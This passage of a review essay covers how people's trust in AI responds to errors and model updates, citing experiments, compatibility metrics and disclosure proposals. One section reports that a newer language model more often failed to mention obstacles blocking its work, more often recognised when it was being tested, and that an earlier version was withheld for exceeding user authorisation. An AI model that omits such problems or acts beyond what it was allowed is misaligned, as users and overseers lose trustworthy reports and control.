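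Participants rated their trust once, after the last image, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.72 when a serious error came last and 3.35 when a minor one did. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." In the military setting, trust after a serious final error was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than in several conditions with a minor error or none. The differences in the social media setting were not significant.

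That reaction is sensible, since some errors do more harm than others. The evidence on timing is weaker. Average trust differed only slightly, at 3.01 when the error came last and 3.11 when it came first. In the military setting, the significant comparisons did not include the clearest test of timing, a serious error at the end against a serious error at the start. Only about 23 people saw each of the experiment's 16 versions.

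A research project described in Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI* found instead that early errors damaged trust more than late ones, even if the AI was accurate afterwards. The two findings may be compatible, because an early error can affect how people see everything that follows, while a late one is fresh in their minds when a researcher asks for a rating. Freel and colleagues asked for a rating only once, so their experiment cannot show whether the drop after a final error would have lasted.

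It can also be right to give recent errors more weight if an AI's accuracy can change. An error on the last image might be the start of a decline, whereas 13 correct answers after an early error suggest that nothing is wrong now. But a single error is very little evidence of a decline, and if accuracy never changes, an error is equally informative whenever it comes. Freel and colleagues also warn that developers could exploit people's attention to recent results by arranging an AI's outputs to end on a success.

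### Whether errors count for more than successes

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that earlier research on automation found that failures affect trust much more than successes do. An experiment in *Trust Dynamics and Verbal Assurances in Human Robot Physical Collaboration* shows this pattern over a series of tasks with a robot. Trust rose significantly only between the first and second tasks when the robot was reliable, but fell significantly between most consecutive tasks when it was unreliable.

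Some of this imbalance is correct. Biswas and colleagues' standard for rational updating treats a person's opinion of an AI as an imaginary record of past successes and failures. Someone who thinks an AI is 90% accurate might hold that opinion as firmly as if they had seen nine right answers and one wrong one. One more right answer would raise the estimate to 10/11, or 90.9%, while a wrong one would lower it to 9/11, or 81.8%. The error moves the estimate nine times as far. In general, if p is the accuracy the person expects, the ratio is

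effect of an error / effect of a success = p / (1 − p)

If a person expects an AI to be right 50% of the time, an error should lower their trust as much as a success raises it. The more they trust the AI, the larger the effect of an error should be relative to that of a success. High trust also has less room to rise, and people's trust in the reliable robot was already relatively high after the first task. To show that people overreact to errors, an experiment therefore has to find a larger imbalance than this formula gives.

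In research on algorithm aversion, as Biswas and colleagues describe it, people who see an algorithm make a few errors lose more trust than Bayes' rule would justify, and may stop using it even if it is better than the alternative. This seems to conflict with Biswas and colleagues' own finding that people's beliefs changed only about half as much as they should.

The findings may conflict partly because some studies measure beliefs and others measure choices. Suppose a user thinks an AI is right 80% of the time and that they themselves are right 78% of the time. If an error lowers their estimate for the AI by three points, they now have reason to stop following it entirely. A researcher who records only whether people use the AI could mistake this small change in belief for a dramatic loss of trust. Overreaction and underreaction can also both be real, as they were in Massey and Wu's experiments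 with coloured balls.

A loss of trust can become permanent if people stop using an AI. In the betting game, participants learned whether every answer was right, including those they had rejected. Outside the laboratory, someone who stops using an AI may no longer see its answers, and so cannot discover that it has improved. Running the system in the background, as Michigan did with its old sepsis model, avoids this problem if someone checks the results and reports them to users.

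### Longer use and professional users

Trust can recover over longer periods. *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, a doctoral thesis from December 2025, includes an experiment in which people planned deliveries with an AI in four sessions over two weeks while its performance changed. Across the thesis's five studies, trust and reliance followed different paths. Some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, and for a time they relied on the AI too much or too little. People tolerated an AI's errors better as they became more familiar with it. According to the thesis, such a recovery in trust is not always appropriate, since people can also get used to errors that ought to worry them.

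*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports interviews with logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. They readily pointed out its flaws but had still come to trust it. Inconsistent behaviour disrupted that trust, as did frequent attempts to improve the system, which made it harder to understand and control. The interviews rely on the recollections of people who had kept working with the AI, so they may give too favourable a picture of how trust develops.

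The expert planners also overrode some of the AI's correct decisions because they wanted to protect their colleagues' well-being. A laboratory experiment would score this as under-reliance, but the planners could trust the AI's calculations completely and still reject its plan in favor of a goal the score doesn't measure.

Most of these experiments differ from real work mainly in how quickly people get feedback. Participants in the betting game learned the outcome within seconds, while a doctor may wait weeks or never find out. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses might also weaken strong feelings of trust or mistrust. Rewards and penalties in their game were equal, whereas a missed tumour does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

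An AI can also be easier to judge in real work. By design, participants in the game knew nothing about the subject, but a doctor can examine the patient and a delivery planner knows the roads. They may therefore recognise an error before the outcome is known. Experiments with online workers could understate how well professionals track changes in an AI's accuracy. They could also overstate it if professionals seldom learn the outcomes.

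Long use may also change the user. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that studies over time have examined whether people rely on AI appropriately, but not whether they keep the ability to reason without it. It cites evidence that AI support can improve people's performance while making them worse at judging their own accuracy. It also describes Riedl and Bogert's study of chess players, in which how players chose to use AI feedback determined whether they improved or stagnated.

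A loss of skill would also change when the user should rely on the AI. If a user was once more accurate than the AI, but relying on it has made them the less accurate of the two, they should now follow advice they used to be right to overrule, even though the AI has not changed.

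## Model updates that raise accuracy and mislead users

Developers retrain models to keep up with dataset shift, or replace them with better ones. The new version may be more accurate overall and still leave its users making more errors, because they have learned where the old version fails and the new one fails on different cases. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can happen and proposed a way to measure and limit it.

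A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, opens with a hypothetical doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year the doctor has learned to rely on it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these errors and keeps accepting its advice about those patients.

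### An assistant that improved and cost its users money

To test the idea, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which an AI assistant named Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. The workers could not judge for themselves, because the researchers had set the right answers at random. They could accept Marvin's answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 if it was wrong, or choose "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing.

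Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, so accepting every answer would also earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0). Workers could make money only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong, such as those that were both blue and square. They could learn this because they saw the result after each object.

Halfway through the 150 objects, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the new version made errors only where the old one had, for example on small blue squares, and these workers did better than they would have with no update. For others, the new version also made errors on objects the old one had got right. These workers did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, and their results stabilized again only after they had learned the new error pattern.

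The payoffs help explain this. A worker who knew Marvin's errors perfectly would earn 3.2 cents per object before the update and 3.4 cents after it, so there was little to gain. But if all the new errors fell on objects for which the worker had learned to accept Marvin's recommendation, earnings would drop to 0.2 cents per object until the worker noticed. Bansal and colleagues set a high penalty for errors to imitate high-stakes work. They also gave feedback within seconds, which probably sped up relearning.

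### The same loss in 100 cases

An update can do lasting harm even when errors carry no special penalty. Suppose 100 cases come in two types that the user can tell apart, 60 of type A and 40 of type B. The user alone is right on 85% of each type. The old model is right on all 60 type A cases but only 20 type B cases, and the new model is right on 54 and 36. The update raises the model's total from 80 right answers to 90. The table shows how many cases the user gets right.

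| What the user does | With the old model | With the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the model on everything | 80 | 90 |
| Follows it on A, decides B alone | 94 | 88 |
| Follows it on B, decides A alone | 71 | 87 |
| Decides everything alone | 85 | 85 |

The update helps a user who never questions the model but hurts one who has learned where the model is weak. High functional specificity of trust is normally an advantage, but here it makes the user vulnerable.

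By relearning which type to delegate, the user recovers only two of the six lost answers. The best policy is now to follow the model on everything, which gives 90 correct answers. The new model's errors fall equally on both types, so knowing the type no longer helps the user avoid them. The old model made twice as many errors, but it made them on cases the user could answer instead.

The user may get fewer than 90 cases right. Someone who notices the new errors on type A may start deciding those cases alone too, and will then get only 85 right. A user who decides type B cases without looking at the model will not see that it has improved on them.

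### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves the old version's successes with a compatibility score:

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. If the new model in the example keeps 72 of the old model's 80 correct answers, its compatibility is 72/80, or 90%. This is no better than would be expected if the two models' errors were independent, since a 90% accurate model would then get about 90% of the old model's successes right. The lowest possible score with these two accuracies is 87.5%.

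The score also does not reflect where the lost answers were. In the example, six of the eight were on type A and two were on type B, where the user was already ignoring the model. A different update could keep all 60 correct answers on type A and get 30 right on type B, including 12 of the old model's 20. It would also be 90% accurate and keep 72 of 80, but the user's total would stay at 94 with no relearning.

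Bansal and colleagues also describe a narrower concept, local compatibility, which covers only the cases where a particular user trusts the model. A developer with thousands of users seldom knows when each of them trusts the model, so it has to use the overall score instead.

### Training a model to keep its old successes

Ordinary training ignores the previous version. It adjusts the new model to reduce a loss, L, which for each training case is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty:

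L_c = L + λ × D

D, which they call dissonance, equals L on cases the old version got right and zero on all others. λ sets the weight of D, so cases the old version got right count more in training. With λ at 2, a new model that gives the correct answer a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69 on a case the old version got wrong and 2.08 on a case the old version got right.

Before trying the penalty, the researchers checked how compatible updates are without it. They trained an old version of each model on 200 examples and a new version on 5,000, and repeated this 500 times.

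| Task | Type of model | AUROC, old to new | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a convict reoffend? | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.72 | 72% |
| | Neural network | 0.59 to 0.73 | 53% |
| Will a borrower default? | Logistic regression | 0.72 to 0.77 | 66% |
| | Neural network | 0.70 to 0.80 | 63% |
| Will a patient die in hospital? | Logistic regression | 0.68 to 0.77 | 40% |
| | Neural network | 0.71 to 0.84 | 76% |

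The 40% figure needs careful interpretation. A model that gets wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor got right can be more accurate overall only if the predecessor was right on less than 63% of cases, so this model's accuracy may have fallen even though its AUROC rose. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is also probably a bigger change than most updates to a working product.

With the penalty, the logistic regression models could become noticeably more compatible with little loss of performance. Beyond a certain point, further gains in compatibility reduced performance much more. Two other penalties, which trained the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, did worse because the old model was a poor one to imitate.

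Whether the loss of accuracy is worth accepting depends on how people use the model. In the 100-case example, a version that got all 60 type A cases and 27 type B cases right would be 87% accurate, three points below the new model. The discriminating user would still get 94 cases right, but someone who follows the model on everything would get three fewer right than with the new model.

Because users differ in which cases they trust a model on, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusted the penalty for each user. In one set of results, the best version for each user improved the trade-off by 4% to 60%, though several of the methods made it worse for some users. Developers can run such checks with the open-source library described in Backward Compatibility ML's *Project Overview*.

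### Whether people notice an update

The workers in Bansal and colleagues' game could see that Marvin had started to get familiar objects wrong. Without such feedback, people may not notice an update. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 people use face recognition software to find matches for portraits from the American Civil War. Each person did eight searches, each with either a 2017 or a 2021 model chosen at random. After every search but the first, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous one.

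Participants were right 49% of the time about whether the model had changed. They said it had changed in 57% of cases where it had and 62% of cases where it had not. The task was hard because most searches involved a new portrait, which would alter the results whichever model was running. Ordinary clinical work has the same difficulty, since consecutive patients are seldom identical.

Participants nevertheless rated the newer model as more accurate, giving it 34 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 18 for the older model. With the newer model, they also spent about 17 seconds less on each search and found 63% of the true matches on their screen, compared with 56% with the older one. Much of this may be because they had fewer candidates to look through, as the newer model returned about 20 in the researchers' own tests and the older one nearly 400.

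So trust moved in the right direction, although people could not tell that anything had changed. But they did not get better at telling true matches from false ones. The share of their claimed matches that were correct stayed at about 81%, and when the results contained no true match, their false positive rate was about a quarter with either model.

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, did the reverse by telling people about an update and changing the AI's explanations while keeping its advice the same. In one experiment, participants used a short list of features to judge whether mushrooms were poisonous, with help from an AI that highlighted the two features that mattered most to its prediction. After 15 mushrooms, the researchers announced an update. The highlighted features stayed the same for some participants, while nearly all of them changed for others. A second experiment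 asked participants to predict who would default on a loan, a subject most people have some opinions about.

People noticed the new explanations in both experiments but followed the advice about as often as before. In the loan experiment, however, their stated trust and satisfaction changed depending on whether the new explanations fit common beliefs about borrowers better or worse than the old ones. Users could therefore like or dislike an update for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, and a developer who surveyed them afterwards would learn little about whether they were now relying on the model where they should.

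### Choosing between an old version and a new one

People also tend to keep updates that make a system worse. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people train a simple software agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent, corrected its moves and got an updated version chosen to fit their corrections. Most then saw the old and new versions side by side and decided which to keep. The researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse.

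The experiment varied the grid on which people watched the two versions play. When they watched on the grid they had just given corrections on, they chose the better version in only 42% of the cases in which the update had made the agent worse across a range of grids. When the researchers instead picked the grid on which the two versions' scores differed most, people chose the better version 73% of the time.

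The 42% result is worse than guessing, probably because the demonstration was misleading. The software had selected each update to match corrections made on the demonstration grid, so the update was likely to look good there however it performed elsewhere. A hospital could make the same mistake by testing an update on the patients whose cases had prompted it.

People who saw the most revealing grid also got better agents than those who saw a random one or none. But they were not clearly more satisfied with the demonstrations, and people who saw the familiar grid felt they better understood how their corrections had changed the agent. Developers who rely on users' preferences to decide how to present an update may therefore choose the less useful option.

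Selecting the most revealing case was easy in this game because the software could calculate every score. For a medical model, a developer can find the patients on whom two versions disagree most, but needs confirmed diagnoses to know which version is right. The participants were also not experts, and the researchers measured only once, at the end, whether participants would let the agent play for them.

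### Update opacity

Hatherley (2025) argues in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that updating creates a problem of understanding as well as one of habit. Suppose a doctor enters a patient's details and gets a diagnosis. After an update, the system gives a different diagnosis for a second patient whose details are the same in every relevant respect. If the doctor cannot explain the difference, the system has what Hatherley calls update opacity. The same problem can arise for a doctor who works at two hospitals that have each retrained the system on their own patients.

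Doctors already have to decide what to do when their judgment conflicts with the output of an AI they cannot question. Updates add the problem of new outputs that conflict with the AI's earlier ones. The newer answer is not necessarily better, since retraining on additional data can lower accuracy for some groups or even overall. Hatherley thinks users may defer to it anyway because they are tired or assume the latest version must be the best. Not knowing what has changed may also slow the relearning that Bansal and colleagues observed.

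One objection is that human advice changes too. A consultant may give different advice from last year's without saying why, and medical guidelines change often. Hatherley replies that a colleague can answer questions about a change of mind, that small changes in what a person knows seldom alter their advice dramatically, and that one model can affect far more decisions than one expert. Unexplained changes in human guidance also do harm. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, frequent changes to the rules on protective equipment confused doctors and made them distrustful.

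The reply's point about asking questions is weaker than it looks. Hatherley criticises AI explanation tools for producing rationalisations after the fact, but a consultant's explanation for changing their opinion may be a rationalisation too. The point about scale still holds.

Ordinary explanation tools do not solve the problem, because they describe how the current version reached its answer and not how it differs from the previous one. Nor does testing the update before release, if the test covers only the model. Hatherley considers several remedies aimed at the change itself:

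- **Explanations that compare versions.** These would answer a question such as "why did this patient get diagnosis Y when the last version gave a similar patient Z?" Little work on them exists. They would probably only approximate the real reasons, and could make users overconfident or overload them.
- **Running reports.** Developers could issue an "update card" with each new version, listing changes in its accuracy, training data and known weaknesses. This becomes impractical if updates come every other day, and Hatherley doubts that general facts about a model help someone to interpret a particular answer.
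- **Compatibility.** Keeping the old version's correct answers means fewer surprises, but it can limit how much the update improves the model. It also requires knowing which answers were correct, and for conditions such as sepsis doctors have no single agreed test.

How much Hatherley's doubts about update cards matter depends on what the user needs to know. Someone deciding whether to follow the model needs to know where its accuracy has changed, but often doesn't need to know why. The workers in the Marvin game relearned the error pattern without knowing how Marvin worked. In the 100-case example, a card stating that accuracy had fallen from 100% to 90% on type A and risen from 50% to 90% on type B would be enough to take the user from 88 correct decisions to 90. Reasons matter more when two versions disagree about one patient and have similar accuracy for that kind of patient.

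The compatibility penalty discourages the new version from changing answers that the records count as correct. If the records are biased, as in the example of heart failure in women, the penalty will push the new version to keep missing the same cases, which is a more serious problem than a shortage of tests.

Hatherley suggests that, until better remedies exist, developers should often prefer interpretable models for high-stakes work, because users can follow their reasoning. Giving up some accuracy may be worthwhile if people and model then do better together, though Hatherley accepts that whether they do is an open question. Users who can read an updated model's rules still have to learn them, and Wang and Yin's participants saw that the AI's reasons had changed but followed it as often as before.

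### Disclosing only the changes that matter

Telling users about every update would bury the important ones, while telling them nothing leaves them with outdated habits. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, propose a middle course. The developer keeps a list of measurements that together describe whether the system is working properly, such as its accuracy, its robustness and how well human oversight functions. Large changes, such as a new purpose for the system, are a matter for regulators. For smaller changes that remain within approved limits, the rule is:

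disclose the update if Δ(m₀, mₜ) > ε

Here m₀ is the list of measurements from when the hospital began using the system, mₜ lists the same measurements after the update, Δ measures how far apart the two lists are, and ε is the threshold. The simplest Δ is the sum of the absolute differences.

Their example is a system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient to a specialist centre or wait and reassess. After eight months, new software on the hospitals' scanners changes the images slightly, so the developer retrains the model on recent cases. Overall performance improves a little, but the model now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate strokes, and borderline cases switch between treatment and transfer more often.

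Emergency doctors have no time to read technical documents. Ferrario and Hatherley would therefore put a short banner on the screen doctors already use, giving the date of the update and warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. Tapping the banner would show which recommendations had changed, for which patients and in which direction. A full record would go to managers and auditors.

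They also imagine a case without the banner. Four days after the update, a junior doctor who does not know about it keeps an elderly patient under observation who should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient gets worse. The developer can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. The rule would create a record that the developer had disclosed the update and the hospital had acknowledged it. If the developer had judged the update to be below the threshold, it would answer for that decision.

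### Who sets the threshold

Ferrario and Hatherley leave the measurements and thresholds to be chosen case by case, with a written justification. In practice, the developer would make much of this choice. It has the test results but also has a reason to set the threshold high, because each disclosure invites awkward questions. The hospital bears more of the harm from an undisclosed change but usually knows less about the model. Holding the developer responsible for updates that fell below the threshold gives it some incentive to set the threshold sensibly, although this works mainly after something has gone wrong.

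An average can hide a change that matters to one group. Suppose one stroke patient in five is over 75, and an update lowers the model's accuracy for these patients from 90% to 80% while raising it for everyone else from 90% to 94%. Overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91.2%. If the list contains only overall accuracy and the threshold is three points, the rule does not trigger a disclosure. If the list contains separate figures for the two age groups, the differences add up to 14 points and the rule does trigger one. The update in Ferrario and Hatherley's example crosses the threshold, but it would do so only if someone had already chosen to measure elderly patients separately.

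Eyuboglu et al. (2024) raise the same concern about image-recognition services that companies rent from large providers. An update could make such a service less accurate on historic photographs, which would matter a great deal to a newspaper with a large archive but little to most other customers.

Measuring more groups also adds more noise to the total. Suppose the developer tracks 20 groups and tests each version on a different set of 100 patients from every group. Even if both versions are 90% accurate in every group, chance differences between them will add up to about 68 points, so a real fall of ten points in one group would be hard to detect. Checking for the largest change in any single group would work better, but chance alone would still produce a change of at least ten points in roughly three out of ten updates. Testing both versions on the same patients reduces the noise, because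 an unusually hard set of cases then affects both.

Accuracy can also stay the same for every group while the advice changes. On a yes-or-no question, two versions that are each correct for 90% of elderly patients could disagree on up to 20% of them. The list therefore needs to include how often the recommendation has changed, which is close to what a compatibility score measures.

Ferrario and Hatherley's rule compares each update with the system as it was when the hospital began using it. This catches small changes that add up to a large one, but it can miss large changes since the last disclosure. Suppose accuracy for elderly patients drops from 90% to 84%, the developer discloses this, and doctors learn to be more careful. If the next update raises accuracy to 89%, the rule requires no disclosure because the system is within three points of where it started, but doctors are still relying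 on the 84% figure. Resetting the baseline to the current version after each disclosure would fix this.

Nobody has yet tested whether such banners improve doctors' decisions. Doctors can't tell from a warning that recommendations "may differ" whether the new ones are better, and staff who already dismiss pop-ups may dismiss this one. A hospital could learn more by running both versions on last month's patients before switching and showing its doctors the cases where the advice changed. It would need notice of the update and access to both versions.

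## Language models that change behind the same name

A hosted language model runs on its provider's computers. People use it through an app or through their own software, which sends requests to a model by name. The provider decides which version that name refers to, and users can rarely count on notice of an update or access to the old version.

Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes two ways a language model service can change behind the same name. In version drift, the provider keeps the same model but changes its delivery, for example the infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model itself.

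Providers' own documents describe both version drift and product drift. OpenAI says it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can change a model's output. Anthropic brought its Fable 5 model back into service on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter but the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Both are examples of version drift. Product drift happened on 8 October 2026, when Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the switch in its changelog, but a customer who looked only at the model's answers would not have known.

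### One model a year apart

Facchini tested whether findings about a hosted model still hold a year later. The study measured bias, not accuracy. Language models played an investor who reads a start-up's pitch and decides whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, sending 248,400 requests in all.

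Of the four models tested in 2025, only a dated version of GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. Developers choose dated versions because they are supposed to stay fixed. The table shows five of the nine effects that Facchini tracked in this model, each given as the difference in the amount invested, in standard deviations.

| GPT-4.1's preference | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 |
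|---|---|---|---|
| Elite over non-elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Female over male founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French over white American name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Chinese over US university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
| British over US university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The prompts were identical in both years, and the nine effects together changed more than chance would explain. But no single effect passed the strictest test, which allows for the small number of founder names. The French result, for instance, is based on only six French names. The answers also cannot show whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or replaced it without saying so.

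Every model from all five providers preferred founders from elite universities, though not always in the same form. DeepSeek's old model funded elite graduates seven percentage points more often than others, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the gap in amount between elite graduates and others fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, so a check of the amounts alone would have suggested that the bias had shrunk.

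A user who had learned that language models tend to favour elite graduates would therefore have been right throughout, even after the details they had learned about a particular model went out of date. This is one kind of bias in one task, so it does not show that general beliefs about language models always stay accurate for longer than specific ones.

Large differences can also appear within weeks. Between September and October 2026, the gap in Claude Fable 5.1's investments nearly doubled, from about €37,000 to €71,000, although the model name was the same in every response. Facchini repeated the test only once, so this could be ordinary variation between runs.

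### The same score with different right answers

*Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (Fox, Robles and colleagues, 2026) tested accuracy over a shorter period. The researchers asked two AI tools to classify 12 school mathematics tasks by the kind of thinking each requires, from recalling facts to open-ended reasoning. Experts had already classified the same tasks. The tools were Google's Gemini and Coteach, an education tool built on Anthropic's Claude. The researchers tested both in October 2025 and again seven weeks later, after Google had moved Gemini from version 2.5 Flash to 3 Flash. Coteach does not publish its version changes.

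| Tasks judged correctly, out of 12 | Gemini | Coteach |
|---|---|---|
| First test | 7 | 9 |
| Seven weeks later | 7 | 6 |
| Correct both times | 4 | 5 |

Gemini got seven tasks right both before and after the update, but three of the seven were different. Its update compatibility, the share of previously correct tasks that it still got right, was therefore 4/7, or 57%, about what we would expect from two unrelated judges who each get seven tasks right. Coteach got four tasks wrong that it had previously got right, and one right that it had previously got wrong.

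Twelve tasks provide very little evidence. A tool that gets seven of them right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 32% to 81%. If Coteach's five changed answers had been equally likely to become right or wrong, a split at least as uneven as four to one would happen three times in eight. Fox and colleagues report only one result per task on each date, and language models can answer the same question differently from one minute to the next. A tool that never changed and had a 58% chance of being right on each task would still switch between right and wrong on about six of the 12, and Gemini switched on six. Gemini is probably less erratic than that, but the study can't separate the effect of the update from ordinary randomness.

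If the two patterns are real, Gemini's is harder for a user to notice. A teacher who repeated the test would see a lower score for Coteach but little or no change for Gemini. The teacher would probably not notice the change in everyday use either, because Gemini would make errors about as often as before. Yet what the teacher had learned about Gemini's strengths would be wrong. Of the three tasks that use a procedure to build understanding, Gemini at first got two right and missed the third, and later got only the third right.

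Fox and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, no better than chance. The older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task over those months. OpenAI had not disclosed when or how it updated either model.

### Beliefs about what models cannot do

A model's improvement can also mislead users, who may keep rejecting help that has become good. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 simple video games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People with no preparation solved all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, every leading AI model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The table shows how the official scores, which exclude software tailored to a model or to the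 games, changed over the next eight months.

| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of those tested | 0.37% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |

The September figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November one from ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's (2026) *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In July, Alberto asked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* how a model that could help train another AI could fail at more than nine in ten games that most people beat fairly easily. Alberto also noticed that the scores were on course to reach the top by the end of the year. Anyone who remembered only the failure had an outdated belief within two months.

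The scoring makes the change look more abrupt than it was. A model's score on each level is

(human's actions / AI's actions)²

up to a maximum of 100%. An AI that needs ten times as many actions as the human scores 1%, and one that needs 1.25 times as many scores 64%. A score near zero can therefore hide some ability, and a steady gain in efficiency can look like a sudden leap.

A model that scores higher on a set of puzzle games has not necessarily improved at every similar task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private test of puzzle games called Witness. Opus 5 worked out the hidden rules of a familiar kind of puzzle before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. News of a better model is a good reason to retry tasks that earlier versions failed, but not to trust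 it more on every task.

The software around a model can affect performance as much as the model itself. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with a software layer adapted to it, compared with 62.7% on the standard setup. A provider could make a product much better or worse by changing only this software, which would be version drift on a large scale.

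### Better at the work but less open about obstacles

A new version can also improve at a task while giving a less complete account of what it did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of multistep professional work. The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked their work.

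This matters because people who hand over a long task may read only the model's summary. Suppose someone asks for a total from five spreadsheets and the model can't open one. The old version would have mentioned the problem, but the new one totals the other four without mentioning it. The user's habit of trusting the summary is now unsafe, even if the new version is better with spreadsheets. Trust in a model's work should be separate from trust in its reports, which is another argument for functional specificity.

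OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding tool, substantially reduced the omissions. The same model may therefore disclose more in one product than in another, and a later edit to the instructions could change how much it discloses.

Steady alignment scores are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a model that can recognise a test may behave differently in ordinary use. OpenAI's system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

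Providers catch some of these changes before release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI withheld an earlier version that was more capable at complex tasks but less reliable at explaining what it had done and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised.

### Errors on easy and hard tasks

Language models sometimes fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks put people off more than errors on hard ones. The 577 participants, all US adults, watched an AI try to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. It failed on one, three or five, and the failures were all on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones.

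Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, each worth 50 cents if the AI succeeded. The rules made it best to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth. The average bid was 27 cents among those who had seen one error, 24 cents among those who had seen three, and 21 cents among those who had seen five.

The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to lower bids more, because such errors are more surprising. Average bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 after hard ones, a difference that was not significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if it is clear enough to learn. People accept calculators, for example, which are superhuman at arithmetic but cannot converse. The experiment showed the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern fairly clear. A hosted model's pattern is harder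 to learn, and an update may change it before the user has learned it.

Bids also changed little with accuracy. For someone who expects the error rate to continue, going from one error in ten to five in ten lowers the value of a chance at 50 cents from 45 cents to 25. Bids fell by six cents, less than a third as much. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their skill. Average bids also don't show whether people became more cautious only about the kind of diagram the AI had got wrong.

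### How people divide tasks among models

Many people now choose among several models. In *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten people in their twenties kept diaries of their AI use for four days, producing 129 entries, and then gave interviews. All ten had a main model and turned to others for particular purposes. Four had the same main model at work and at home, three used theirs only for work, and three had different main models for work and home.

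They switched between models for several reasons. Some used different models for different stages of a job, such as ChatGPT for brainstorming and Claude for polishing the text. Others used a fast model for small requests and a slower, stronger one when errors would be serious. Four checked important answers with a second model.

The participants therefore showed a good deal of functional specificity, but they often based their trust on impressions instead of records of accuracy. Three of them had formed a lasting view from an early experience. One still trusted Claude for writing because it had once seemed calm and clear, while ChatGPT seemed to be showing off. The model behind that impression may since have been replaced. Others took advice from experts on social media or from friends, and one switched whenever a new model scored higher on a coding benchmark. These sources can alert people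 to a new model, but they are unlikely to reveal that a familiar one has become better or worse at a particular task.

Some habits could also keep users from noticing a decline. Four participants sometimes stayed with a model to avoid explaining their background again to another one. Three tended to blame their own prompts for a bad answer and kept rewriting them. Rewriting is often sensible, but after an unannounced update a person may spend an hour fixing a prompt that worked the week before.

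Checking one model against another would not have exposed the bias in Facchini's test, because the models from all five providers favoured elite graduates.

Pyo and colleagues recruited people who already used at least two models regularly, so the study can't show how common these habits are. It also recorded people's reasons for choosing a model but didn't check whether the choice was right.

### Fixed versions and their limits

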